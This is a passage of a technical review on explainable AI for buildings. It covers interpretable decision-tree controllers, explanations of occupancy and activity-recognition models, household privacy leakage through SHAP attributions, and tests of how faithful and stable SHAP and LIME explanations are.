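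The repaired leaves guarantee only that the controller's command is in the right direction, not that the room will warm up in time. The comfort estimate is even weaker because it relies on the learned building model. An and colleagues argue that checking one step ahead is as good as checking many. That would be true if every comfortable state led to another, but about 5% do not. If the steps were independent, a room with a 94.6% chance of staying comfortable at each step would have only a 33% chance of staying comfortable for five hours. The real figure is probably higher, since failures are likely to cluster in certain weather.

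A person could not read all 599 leaves, let alone 1,646, but could follow the path behind any one decision. Software can check every path. Smaller trees might have worked just as well, because performance stopped improving after about 100 training examples, and a tree fitted to 100 examples can have at most 100 leaves.

This tree outperformed the controller it came from, while the Karlsruhe tree lost most of the gain. Keeping the most frequent setpoint removed the random choices, which probably helped. Small errors also matter less in a setpoint than in a battery command. The heating system works towards the setpoint, so a slightly wrong one leaves the room slightly too warm or too cold, whereas errors in battery commands add up.

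### Differentiable decision trees

An ordinary tree chooses one branch at each question, so a tiny change in a threshold either has no effect or flips a decision. A differentiable tree gives each branch a probability instead:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βx − φ)))

where x is the set of inputs, β their weights and φ the threshold. If the only input is a price of 27 cents, the weight is 1 and the threshold is 25 cents, the tree gives 88% to the "expensive" branch and 12% to the other. The output now changes smoothly with the threshold, so software can adjust all the questions by gradient descent, as it does for a neural network. After training, each question becomes an ordinary yes-or-no test of the input with the largest weight.

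*Distill2Explain* (Gokhale, Karimi Madahi and colleagues, 2024) used this method to imitate a DQN controller for a home battery, in a simulation with demand and solar data from a Belgian household. With trees of only two or three levels of questions, the household's costs were about 5% higher than with the original controller, but 20–25% lower than with a standard rule that uses as much of the home's own solar power as possible. One tree charged the battery only when solar output was high and demand was low. These figures are averages over five training runs. With a simple day-and-night price, two of the five runs were clearly worse than the others.

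Gokhale and colleagues also mapped the decisions of both controllers in a simplified case without solar panels. When demand was low and the battery nearly full, the DQN controller discharged the battery even at very low prices, which the researchers found hard to understand. The trees followed simpler and more consistent rules. This is an advantage if a tree runs the battery, but a tree used only to explain the DQN controller hides behaviour that an engineer should investigate.

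A full tree doubles in size with each extra level, even where the policy is simple. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025) therefore add one question at a time, at the leaf that differs most from the original policy. They keep the earlier questions fixed while training each new one, so a late change near the top can't disrupt the branches below.

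The researchers tested trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 questions on BOPTEST's heat-pump house. The inputs were the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lower comfort limit. Over 14 test days, the larger asymmetric trees came closer to the original policy's reward than full trees with the same number of questions, and their training was more stable. The reward combines discomfort and electricity cost, which the researchers do not report separately, so readers can't tell whether a tree saved energy by letting the house get colder. The researchers also assume that fewer questions make a tree easier to understand, but they did not test this on people.

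### Trees trained without a black box

A decision tree trained by imitation is judged on how closely it copies another controller's decisions, but the building's owner cares about cost and comfort. Ruddick notes that a simple controller may perform well by behaving differently from a complex one. Ruddick's thesis introduces TreeC, which searches directly for a tree that performs well. It represents each tree as a list of numbers for the inputs, thresholds and actions, with 61 numbers for a tree of 20 questions.

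TreeC generates a batch of decision trees, runs each as the controller in a simulation, and uses the best ones to guide the next batch. Each tree's score covers the whole simulated period, so it includes the effect of any errors that compound. After the search, TreeC removes branches that no simulated state reached. For the BOPTEST heat pump, the search took 12,000 simulations and about six hours on 80 parallel processor threads.

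Ruddick compared TreeC with published results for other controllers, using three electricity tariffs and two test periods of two weeks each. The table gives the average gap between each type of controller and the best result in each test. One degree-hour of discomfort means the house was 1 °C outside the comfort range for an hour.

| Controller | Extra cost (euros per square metre) | Extra discomfort (degree-hours) |
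|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning combined with predictive control | 0.018 | 3.42 |
| TreeC | 0.033 | 0.42 |
| Predictive control | 0.037 | 2.91 |
| Standard rules | 0.208 | 6.05 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.266 | 24.41 |

For a house of 192 square metres, the difference between TreeC and the standard rules is about 34 euros over two weeks. The reinforcement learning figure averages many designs, some of them poor, but TreeC also beat the design with exactly the same inputs and actions. The set-up gave TreeC some advantage, because Ruddick trained a separate tree for each test on the two weeks just before it. The predictive controllers had perfect forecasts, so their results are also better than they would be in practice.

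All the trees in these tests kept the room at around 21.2 °C, just above the lower comfort limit of 21 °C. An engineer who reads such a tree might decide that a well-adjusted thermostat would do. It would be much harder to recognise that a neural network was acting like a thermostat.

Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, tested TreeC on real equipment. They reproduced the electrical circuits of four houses, each with a real battery and solar panels, and used electric heaters to imitate household demand and car charging. Over 48 days between April and June 2024, operating the houses cost 171.7 euros with either TreeC or simple rules, 172.8 with predictive control and 216.1 with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning controller was still learning and had only 12 days in each house. All four controllers had a safety layer,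 which changes commands that would overload the grid connection. Even so, reinforcement learning exceeded the connection's limit by a total of 593.9 Wh, compared with 27.1 Wh for TreeC.

TreeC saved no money compared with simple rules, and its trees helped the researchers find out why. The cost in house 3 was the furthest from what perfect forecasts would have achieved. Its tree charged the battery from midnight until three in the afternoon, a rule learned from January to March data, when there was little sun. In spring, the house therefore bought power that its solar panels could have supplied. In a simulation, replacing that rule with the simple one cut the total cost by 10.5 euros, enough to make TreeC cheaper than the simple rules.

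The predictive controller also had faults, but the researchers found them only by simulating its behaviour and comparing the costs day by day. On one day, a gap in the measurements had put the previous day's solar readings in the wrong order, so the controller predicted solar power in the middle of the night and charged the car too fast.

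## What do explanations of occupancy and activity models show, and what do they give away?

Occupancy and activity models detect people's presence and behaviour, so an explanation of their output is also a record of what somebody did. When a model labels an activity "bathing", the explanation may include the fact that a sensor detected movement in the shower area at 15:24. Such details can help a developer check whether the model responds to people or to something that coincides with them, such as the time of day, but a stranger could also use them to work out when the resident gets up, cooks and goes out.

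### Pixels, sensor events and time steps

Low-resolution heat sensors can count people without producing images that identify them. Sirmacek and Riveiro (2020), in *Occupancy Prediction Using Low-Cost and Low-Resolution Heat Sensors for Smart Offices*, mounted one on the ceiling of a meeting room. Each frame is an 8 × 8 grid of temperatures, so an explanation of one prediction has 64 attributions, which software can draw as a map of the room.

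Occlusion is one way to measure how much each part of the input contributes to a model's output. Kök and colleagues describe it as replacing parts of the input with a constant, usually zero, and recording how the output changes. On a heat sensor, zero would mean a patch of table at 0 °C, so each pixel's average temperature in the empty room is a better replacement. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that the room is occupied, and replacing the pixels above one chair lowers it to 30%. Occlusion then attributes 60 percentage points to those pixels. For a neural network, a gradient-based map is an alternative.

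Neither kind of map can show whether the heat above the chair comes from a person. Sirmacek and Riveiro found that the empty room was slightly warmer after a meeting than before, probably because the seats and table edges had absorbed body heat. The map for a chair that someone has just left could look much like the map for an occupied one.

In a home, the inputs are usually events from many sensors. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues, 2025) describes DeXAR, which turns a 16-second window of events into an image. Each row is a condition, such as "the stove is on", and time runs from left to right. The attributions form a heatmap over this image, and DeXAR reports every condition whose row has at least one pixel above a threshold. For the label "preparing hot meal", it reported that the stove was on, that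 someone was in the kitchen and that the person's hands were moving.

*Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (Das, Nishimura and colleagues, 2021) explained an LSTM that receives 33 sensor readings for each of 30 one-minute steps. Each activity therefore had 990 attributions, and the software put the top three into a sentence. For longer activities, LIME often chose the same sensor at several consecutive minutes, so the researchers wrote a variant, LIME+, that reports how long each sensor mattered, such as movement in the TV room for six minutes.

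### When a model reads the clock

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on something that happened to coincide with the right answer in its training data. Suppose an occupancy model gives a 90% probability that a seminar room is in use at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday, compared with an average of 40%. SHAP attributes 35 of the 50 extra points to the hour, 10 to the weekday, 3 to carbon dioxide and 2 to airflow. The developer can then give the model sensor readings from an empty room at the same hour. If the prediction hardly falls, the model is relying on the usual timetable and will predict that the room is occupied even when a seminar is cancelled.

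A model that forecasts occupancy can reasonably rely on the time of day. Kim's model predicts whether a room will be in use over the next half hour, and current sensor readings alone cannot show that a class is about to begin. But a model meant to detect people who are already in the room should depend mainly on the sensors.

A model can also infer the time of day from other inputs. The LSTM that Das and colleagues used does not take the hour as an input. Yet when it labelled one case "sleep", LIME's explanation was a low reading at about 1:40 a.m. from the thermostat near the kitchen, followed by the one near the bathroom. Homes often cool down at night, so the model may have used the thermostat readings as a proxy for the time. If so, it could label a quiet, cold afternoon "sleep". Changing only the thermostat readings would test this, and would also show whether LIME had described the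 model correctly.

Sunlight can have a similar effect on heat sensors. Sirmacek and Riveiro measured performance on recordings from two days. Three or four people appear only on the first day, and the second looks sunnier and warmer. A classifier trained on both days could learn that a warm background means no more than two people. A map that highlighted a sunlit patch of table and ignored the seats would expose this. One of their two methods reduces the problem by using a recording of the empty room to compensate for stray heat. They found this method more robust than their classifier, which was highly accurate only when the data contained no stray heat.

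The training data alone can give a developer reason to check whether a model relies on shortcuts. *A computer vision-based model for occupancy detection using low-resolution thermal images* (2025) describes a model based on 4,836 images from a single-person office on one day in August 2024, with the occupant present in 79% of them. A model could score well on such images by learning how one person's chair and screen look when in use, and might then fail in another office.

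### What the 84% preference means

Das and colleagues compared LIME, LIME+, SHAP and Anchors. Anchors searches for an if-then rule that is usually enough to produce the same prediction. LIME took about 6 seconds to produce an explanation, while SHAP and Anchors each took more than 11 minutes.

The researchers first checked 167 explanations from each method. They counted an explanation as accurate if at least one of its three events came from a sensor they had listed as close to the activity. By this measure, 92% of SHAP explanations were accurate, compared with 87% for Anchors and 64% for LIME. The researchers acknowledge that the check measures whether an explanation is credible, not whether it captures how the model works. The kitchen-thermostat explanation of "sleep" failed, although it may have described the model correctly.

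The check is also easy to pass for some activities. Three different sensors picked at random would pass 40% of the time for "sleep" and 58% for "take medicine". The medicine list contains every sensor on the cooking list, so any explanation that passes for cooking would also pass for taking medicine.

For the user study, Das and colleagues recruited 144 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants played a remote carer for Pat, an older person with dementia. For each of up to eight activities, they read what Pat was doing and then five statements in random order: one explanation from each method and the label alone. They chose an explanation over the label in 84% of cases.

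Since four of the five statements were explanations, someone choosing at random would have picked one 80% of the time. The bare label received about 16% of the choices and the four types of explanation averaged 21% each, a much weaker preference for explanations than the headline figure suggests. A direct choice between the label and a single explanation would have measured this preference better. Participants liked LIME's explanations least and had no clear favourite among the other three.

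They also rated all four types of explanation as a better justification than the label alone, and SHAP and Anchors increased their confidence in the system's ability to track Pat. But compared with the label alone, no method made them significantly more likely to believe that the system had identified the activity correctly.

A preference for explanations does not show that people understand the model or can tell when it is wrong. Every label in the study was correct, and every explanation had passed the credibility check. In the researchers' tests of the model, an average of 27% of its labels for each activity were wrong, and it missed 44% of the occasions when the resident took medicine. A carer's extra confidence is useful only if it disappears when the label is wrong, which this study could not test.

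Das and colleagues consider it harmful that LIME and LIME+ made some participants doubt correct labels. One such explanation for "cooking" relied partly on moderate temperatures from a thermostat near the bathroom. If the model did use that thermostat, the participants had good reason for doubt.

The more recent survey by Fiori and colleagues has the same limitation, because its 247 participants rated only explanations of correct classifications. They preferred a language model's wording to DeXAR's fixed sentences. The paper also gives examples of errors that the participants did not see. In one, DeXAR labelled a person preparing a hot meal as "taking medicines", with the explanation that the person was sitting on the couch with the television on. A carer might well notice that this reason is odd, but the survey did not test whether people do.

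### Homes that run on written rules

Some researchers have tested what people understand, but in simulated homes that follow written rules. Software can look up which rule switched on the heater, so such a home is not a black box. Studies of these homes can therefore show how to present a correct explanation, but not whether a post-hoc explanation of a learned model is correct or useful.

*V-SHiNE* (Sadeghi, Scholz and colleagues, 2026) presents a virtual smart home that participants explore in a web browser. For example, a participant who is asked to turn off a heater may find that it stays on. The explanation is that the room is below 15 °C, and a follow-up question can reveal that a window is open. Researchers choose whether explanations appear automatically, on request or in a chat, and the software records everything the participant does.

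In a separate paper, Sadeghi et al. report the main experiment, which compared no explanation, fixed explanations and explanations adapted to the user and the situation, with 159 participants in total. Both kinds of explanation significantly improved task performance and understanding. The adapted ones were not always better than the fixed ones, and their benefit depended on task complexity and the user's preferences. This is stronger evidence than a preference rating because the researchers measured what people did with the explanations. The experiment did not test whether people noticed that an automated decision was wrong.

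Trapp and colleagues compared their counterfactuals with ordinary causal explanations. They recruited 17 participants through personal contacts and showed them six puzzling scenes in a home and an office. In one scene, the lights were at 70% brightness. The causal explanation was that only one person was in the room, and the counterfactual was that the lights would have been at 100% if someone had connected a device to the projector. Participants ranked the two explanations and the option of no explanation.

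Neither causal nor counterfactual explanations were clearly better overall. For language, participants rated causal explanations 4.24 on average and counterfactuals 2.94. For content, counterfactuals were slightly ahead, at 3.65 to 3.53, but with 17 participants the total difference was only two points, so one person could have reversed it. Participants tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactuals when they wanted to change something. However, the scenes where they favoured causal explanations came first, so they may have needed time to get used to counterfactuals.

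*The Effect of Explanation Design on User Perception of Smart Home Lighting* combines ten interviews with an online experiment in which 452 people considered everyday situations involving Philips Hue lights. Participants in the experiment viewed explanations positively, but receiving one could make them feel less in control of the lighting.

### What attributions reveal about a household

A forecast of a home's total electricity use reveals little about the people who live there, but its explanation can reveal much more. Suppose a linear model makes the forecast from the recent use of each appliance. The SHAP value of appliance *i* is then

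φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

where xᵢ is the appliance's use in the past hour, x̄ᵢ is its average hourly use and wᵢ is its weight in the model. Anyone who can estimate the weight and the average can recover the use itself, since xᵢ = x̄ᵢ + φᵢ / wᵢ.

If a kettle averages 0.05 kWh an hour and has a weight of 0.8 in a linear model, its attribution is −0.04 whenever nobody uses it. An attribution of 0.12 at 7 a.m. means it used 0.2 kWh, the energy a 3 kW kettle uses in four minutes, so somebody was at home and awake. A steady −0.04 from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. suggests the household was asleep or away, and the oven's attributions would show when the household cooks. The calculation is less exact for a neural network, but a sudden jump in the kettle's attribution would still be easy to see.

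Appliance readings would reveal all this directly, so a company might keep them private but still show the explanations on a dashboard or share them with another firm. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization*, consider an attacker who sees the SHAP values but not the readings, the model or its training data, and who knows roughly how households use appliances. The attacker may want to learn the household's habits and also find out whether the household's data helped train the model (membership inference).

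### Spreading the attributions out

Sharma and colleagues try to protect households by training the forecaster, an LSTM, to have less distinctive attributions. For each case, the software ignores the signs of the SHAP values and converts them to shares that add up to 1. It then calculates their entropy, which is higher when the shares are more even:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of input *i*. With four appliances and natural logarithms, shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% have an entropy of 0.94, while four equal shares have an entropy of 1.39. The training then minimises

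mean squared error + λ × (α − H)²

where α is the target entropy and λ sets how much the target matters compared with accuracy.

The researchers tested the method on hourly data from three British houses, using the first 80% of each house's records for training. They compared it with an ordinary LSTM on five measures of leakage. Apart from entropy, the measures compare the explanation of one case with that of another, by their values or by how they rank the inputs. Sharma and colleagues interpret higher entropy and divergence, and lower values of the other three, as better privacy. In each cell, the ordinary model comes first and the regularised one second:

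| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 5.99 → 6.03 | 5.34 → 6.22 | 6.58 → 6.60 |
| Similarity | 0.234 → 0.175 | 0.013 → 0.006 | 0.057 → 0.057 |
| Divergence | 0.644 → 0.679 | 0.325 → 0.398 | 0.432 → 0.417 |
| Rank correlation | 0.289 → 0.241 | 0.724 → 0.584 | 0.479 → 0.399 |
| Rank consistency | 0.201 → 0.163 | 0.564 → 0.437 | 0.347 → 0.290 |
| Average forecast error | 0.124 → 0.138 | 0.113 → 0.126 | 0.180 → 0.153 |

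Entropy, which the method directly targets, rose by 17% in house 2 but by less than 1% in the other two. Rank correlation fell by 16–19% in all three houses. Divergence in house 3 moved in the wrong direction. Forecast error rose by 11–12% in two houses and fell by 15% in the third, where the penalty may have reduced overfitting.

These measures are weak evidence that the households are safer. Nobody used the explanations to work out when the residents were at home, asleep or cooking, so the effect on those risks is unknown. The measures are also questionable as tests of membership inference. The similarity measure, for example, compares explanations of test cases with those of training cases. An attacker can identify training cases only if they look different from new ones, so making the two groups less alike could help the attacker.

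A comparison with differential privacy raises the same doubt. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit what anyone can learn about whether a particular record was used. Yet in house 3, the model trained this way had a rank correlation of 0.716, compared with 0.479 for the ordinary model, and a higher correlation is supposed to indicate more leakage. The measure probably reflects something other than membership. The differentially private model also forecast more accurately than the regularised one in two of the three houses.

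Sharma and colleagues state that their explanations remain faithful, but they report no measure of this. SHAP may describe the regularised model as accurately as it did the ordinary one, since the method changes only the model. The explanations are more likely to become less useful than less faithful. A resident who asks why the forecast is high wants to know which appliance is responsible, and the penalty makes a clear answer less likely. Flatter attributions could also make it harder for a developer to spot a shortcut in the model.

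Even so, the toaster's attributions stayed concentrated in all the models, and the oven extractor fan's were still relatively easy to identify after regularisation, so mealtimes may be among the hardest habits to hide. A simpler protection is to limit who sees the details. Residents could see hourly attributions for their own home while the energy company receives only monthly totals, which would not show when anyone used the kettle.

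## How faithful and stable are the explanations?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computes, and stable if it changes little across repeated runs or between similar cases. Researchers use these two words for several different measurements. An explanation can do well on one of them and badly on another, so it helps to keep four tests apart:

| Test | What the tester changes | What a good explanation does |
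|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs | Only the random choices in the explanation software | Stays the same |
| Similar cases | The case, slightly | Changes little, unless the model's output jumps |
| Equally accurate models | The model | Stays the same, if people want to read it as a fact about the building |
| Input change | An input that the explanation ranks highly | Correctly predicts that the output will change |

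Only the input-change test measures faithfulness.

### Running the software again

Repeat runs of Kernel SHAP and LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction because both methods rely on random samples. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured this with a random forest that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Patel explained the same 120 predictions three times with Kernel SHAP and five times with LIME, and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs.

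Much of that gap may come from the settings. Kernel SHAP ran the model on 1,500 sets of inputs with 40 background cases each, or about 60,000 predictions per explanation. LIME used 5,000. Sampling noise usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 12 times as many predictions would make LIME about 3.5 times steadier. A developer who finds LIME erratic should try a larger sample before giving up on it.

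Patel also tested whether grouping people's ages into a few bands changed the attribution for age by more than rerunning the software alone does. For SHAP it did in all six versions of the experiment, but for LIME in only two. An engineer who notices that an attribution has shifted since last month needs to compare the shift with the spread between repeat runs, because a shift no larger than that spread is not evidence of a real change.

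*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "explanation multiplicity" for several valid but substantially different explanations of one prediction. In its example, a fixed model rates a loan applicant as high-risk. One SHAP run gives savings, employment history and the length of the loan as the top three reasons, while another gives the current account, existing credit lines and credit history.

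To find the source of the disagreement, they retrained the model and drew new background data, changing only one at a time. On two small datasets, with 988 and 392 people, retraining caused most of the disagreement. On a dataset of 45,960 people, changing the background data caused more of it. The larger dataset made what the model learned more consistent, but SHAP still used only 100 background cases to represent that dataset. A load forecaster trained on years of meter readings is probably more like the large-dataset case, while a fault classifier trained on a few dozen labelled faults is probably more like the small ones. Confident predictions did not reliably have stable explanations.

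### Why small differences can change the ranking

Whether anyone notices the disagreement depends on how they measure it. Suppose two SHAP runs explain the same load forecast:

| Input | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature | 10.0 kW | 10.0 kW |
| Hour | 3.1 kW | 2.8 kW |
| Sunlight | 3.0 kW | 2.9 kW |
| Humidity | 2.9 kW | 3.0 kW |
| Weekday | 2.8 kW | 3.1 kW |

A common measure is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Here it is 0.45 kW, which looks negligible beside the 10 kW for temperature. But the top three inputs have changed from temperature, hour and sunlight to temperature, weekday and humidity. The Jaccard distance compares the two lists:

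1 − (inputs on both lists) / (inputs on either list) = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8

A distance of 1 would mean that the lists share nothing. Across all their datasets and types of model, Hwang and colleagues found that Euclidean distances suggested stability, while the ranking measures were often close to the values expected for randomly disturbed copies of a common ranking.

Which measure matters depends on what people see. The smart-home software that Das and colleagues tested puts only the top three sensor events into a sentence, so when nearly equal inputs swap ranks, most of the explanation changes. A chart of all five values would show readers that four of the inputs are nearly equal, and the swap would do no harm.

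### Similar cases, and the 38% reduction

Noorchenarboo and Grolinger looked at how much attributions vary from one energy anomaly to another. They trained ten types of neural network on hourly consumption data from a house, a factory, a clinic, a shop and an office building, and explained the anomalies with LIME and four ways of estimating SHAP values. For each combination, they compared random background data with the 100 training windows most similar to the anomaly. Variability is the standard deviation of the attributions across the anomalies. The table shows how far it fell for two of the five methods:

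| Building | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| House | 44.0% | 48.1% (not significant) |
| Factory | 70.3% | 21.1% (not significant) |
| Clinic | 35.7% | 17.9% (not significant) |
| Shop | 32.4% (not significant) | 4.2% (not significant) |
| Office building | 52.1% | 36.1% |

Variability fell in all 25 combinations of building and method, by about 38% on average, and 15 of the reductions were statistically significant. The largest reduction was 80.3%, for another SHAP estimator in the factory.

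A smaller spread is not necessarily an improvement, because the attributions themselves may have shrunk. When the background windows resemble the anomaly, the difference that the SHAP values must add up to is usually smaller, so the attributions and their spread shrink together. If every attribution fell by 38%, the spread would also fall by 38%, and the ranking would not change. Dividing the spread by the average size of the attributions would show how much of the reduction is not explained by smaller attributions.

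Different anomalies should also have different explanations. If a heatwave caused a forecasting error in July and a public holiday caused one in December, a method that gave both errors the same attributions would have no variability and would be useless.

For one anomaly in the house, the network forecast 1.60 and the meter recorded 4.75. The month was the most important input when the background data was random, but recent consumption and the weather ranked highest when the background consisted of similar windows. The network still relied on the month as much as before, but the similar windows probably came from the same time of year, so the month no longer set the anomaly apart from them. In the cooling example, temperature likewise got no credit because both cases were equally hot.

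The method probably makes repeat runs more consistent because it always picks the same 100 windows instead of drawing them at random. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger did not measure this or test faithfulness.

### Is a steadier explanation more faithful?

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that minimising an explanation's sensitivity alone leads, at the extreme, to a constant and trivial explanation. For example, software that printed "outdoor temperature" under every forecast would be perfectly stable.

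A faithful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly because the model does. The small decision tree from the section on feature attribution splits at 28 °C, so it predicts 20 kW for 40 people at 27.9 °C and 60 kW for 40 people at 28.1 °C. The marginal Shapley value for temperature jumps from −7 kW to +24.25 kW. A test that compares explanations for similar cases would count this as instability, but the engineer should worry about the model instead, since the attribution correctly describes its 40 kW change over 0.2 °C.

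Averaging explanations over many slightly altered copies of the case can make them steadier. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, this smoothing makes explanations both less sensitive and more faithful. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) find that, in image-recognition networks, methods that smooth an explanation by simplifying the network also distort the explanation. The two results are compatible because averaging removes error if the jitter comes from random sampling or from tiny fluctuations in the model's output, but hides a real switch like the one at 28 °C. A developer can find out which applies by measuring faithfulness before and after smoothing.

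An explanation can also be stable but misrepresent the data. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, trained boosted trees on synthetic data in which they knew the six relevant inputs. Over 100 resampled versions of the data, the six inputs with the highest average SHAP values had a stability of 0.73, where 1 means the same selection every time. Yet they were almost never the correct six, even though the model separated the two classes almost perfectly. On a second dataset with more examples of the rarer class, two related methods usually found all six, but SHAP rarely did. Because this tests whether explanations are true to the data, SHAP may still have described the model correctly if the model had learned to use other inputs.

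### Equally accurate models

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In buildings, for example, the three tree-based fault classifiers ranked one refrigerant temperature second, third and tenth.

The largest comparison, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), covers 24 datasets, none of them presented as building data. It compares the SHAP rankings of pairs of models that gave the same yes-or-no answer. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Models of the same type agreed much more often than a tree-based model and a linear one did. Thackshanaramana attributes this to interactions between features, which trees can represent but linear models cannot.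 In a building, for example, each person may add more to the cooling load on a hot day.

Models that give the same answer can still differ. For example, two occupancy models can both predict "occupied" when one estimates a probability of 51% and the other 99%. Marginal Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs and the background data, so two models with the same output for every hybrid case would have identical attributions. Most of the disagreement therefore probably reflects real differences between the models, and SHAP may have described each one correctly.

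An explanation that is faithful to the model does little to help someone who wants to learn about the building. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes just one of many equally good models, and another training run could have produced a different model. In the image-recognition experiments of *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), changing only a network's random starting values often led to markedly different attributions for the same predicted class.

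Global rankings can be much steadier. *Consensus and Divergence in Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) compares six ways of ranking the inputs of a boosted-tree model that forecasts solar power at four sites in Calgary. Agreement between the methods was between 0.90 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The main exception was a simple count of how often the trees split on each input. The comparison varied the method but kept the model fixed, and averaging over many cases hides disagreements about individual forecasts. Still, the result suggests that an engineer can rely more on an overall finding, such as that the previous hour's output matters most, than on a ranking of inputs for a single forecast.

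A developer can check for the Rashomon effect by training several versions of the model, using more than one model type if possible, and comparing how they rank the inputs. An input that ranks highly in every version is a better candidate for investigation than an input that ranks highly in only one.

### Changing the important input

Some tests of faithfulness are too easy to pass. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) explains a model of building energy use and a model of power-line faults. It measures SHAP's fidelity by checking whether the attributions and the base value add up to the prediction. SHAP scored 1.00 on the fault model, and the paper concludes that the explanations were faithful. But Kernel SHAP forces its attributions to add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value. Assigning that entire difference to any one input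 and zero to the others would also score 1.00.

A better way to test an explanation is to change the inputs and measure how the output changes. If SHAP ranks carbon dioxide as the main reason an occupancy model predicts "occupied", replacing the carbon dioxide reading with its average should lower the predicted probability of occupancy, and should lower it more than replacing a randomly chosen input would.

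This test has the same weaknesses as permutation importance: the altered case may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output may hardly change if another sensor carries the same information. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that tests based on removing inputs have severe limitations as measures of faithfulness.

Results also vary between datasets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) averages over many models of similar accuracy. On Californian house prices, the violation rate on its faithfulness test was 6% for both SHAP and LIME. On wine quality, it was 26% for SHAP and 20% for LIME. A developer therefore cannot assume that a method found faithful in one study will be faithful for a model of their own building.

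Explanations can also be manipulated. Patel cites experiments in which researchers hid a biased model behind harmless-looking SHAP and LIME explanations, and Hwang and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers hid an input's importance by altering the background data.

### Four methods on 1,262 Irish homes

*Validating Explainer Methods* (Haag, Hopf and Staake, 2026) compared four explanation methods on real household data. The models estimated the yearly electricity use per square metre of 1,262 Irish homes from 14 features, including floor area, the number of adults, electric heating and the number of consumption peaks in a year. SHAP and LIME explained a boosted-tree model. The other two methods were a linear regression and an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up one curve per feature. People can read both of these models directly.

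| | SHAP | LIME | EBM | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the model | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.613 | 0.535 |
| Consistency | 100% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 14.3% |
| Stability | 0.697 | 0.634 | 0.716 | 0.660 |
| Change after replacing the feature that raised the prediction most | −7.273 | −6.884 | −7.914 | −5.320 |
| Change after replacing the feature that lowered it most | +6.372 | +5.535 | +5.060 | +6.200 |

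**Consistency.** Haag and colleagues divided the homes into five groups with similar distributions of electricity use. For each feature, they tested whether the attributions were equally spread out in all five groups. Consistency is the share of the 14 features for which the test found no significant difference. No feature failed for SHAP, one failed for the EBM and two failed for LIME. At the 10% significance level they used, chance alone would make one or two features fail, so these scores do not show that any method is more consistent than the others.

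The linear regression's failure on 12 of 14 features is hard to explain. Its attribution for a feature is a fixed weight multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. The test uses ranks, so it should give the same result for the attributions as for the feature itself, and random groups of homes would rarely differ on so many features. Haag and colleagues suggest that outliers may be responsible. Fitting a new regression in each group would also produce such a score, but the score would then measure something different from the other three. This kind of consistency does not involve repeat runs or rival models.

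**Stability.** The researchers sorted the homes into clusters of similar homes and noted which feature had the most impact in each cluster. With one top feature per cluster, their formula becomes

stability = 1 − [k / (k − 1)] × Σ fⱼ(1 − fⱼ) / (1 − 1/p)

where k is the number of clusters, p is the number of features and fⱼ is the share of clusters in which feature *j* comes top. They averaged the result over 2 to 50 clusters.

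The score is 1 if the same feature ranks first in every cluster. But the clusters contain different kinds of homes, and electric heating may well matter most in one and floor area in another. A method that correctly showed this would score lower. The formula also doesn't measure whether similar homes in the same cluster have similar explanations, which a similar-cases test should do.

The differences between the methods are also small, with the best and worst roughly one cluster in 20 apart. A method that ranks floor area first in 17 of 20 clusters and one other feature first in the remaining three would score 0.71, about the same as the EBM. With a split of 16 to four, it would score 0.64, about the same as LIME.

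To test faithfulness, Haag and colleagues set the feature with the highest attribution in each home to its average and recorded how much the prediction changed. They did the same for the feature that lowered the prediction most. Their formula gives a percentage change, but their text also describes an absolute one, so the unit is unclear. All the average changes were in the expected direction, and the researchers concluded that all four methods were faithful.

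The four methods cannot all be ranked by the size of the change, because they explain three different models. In a linear regression, replacing a feature by its average changes the prediction by exactly that feature's attribution, so the explanation is perfectly faithful. Yet the regression shows the smallest change when the feature that raises the prediction most is replaced, because no single feature moves its predictions very far.

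SHAP and LIME can be compared because they explain the same boosted trees. The change was larger for SHAP in both directions, which suggests it was somewhat better at finding the features that mattered to the model. Haag and colleagues did not test whether this difference was significant or replace a random feature for comparison. The measure also covers only the top feature in each direction, so the other attributions could be wrong without affecting it.

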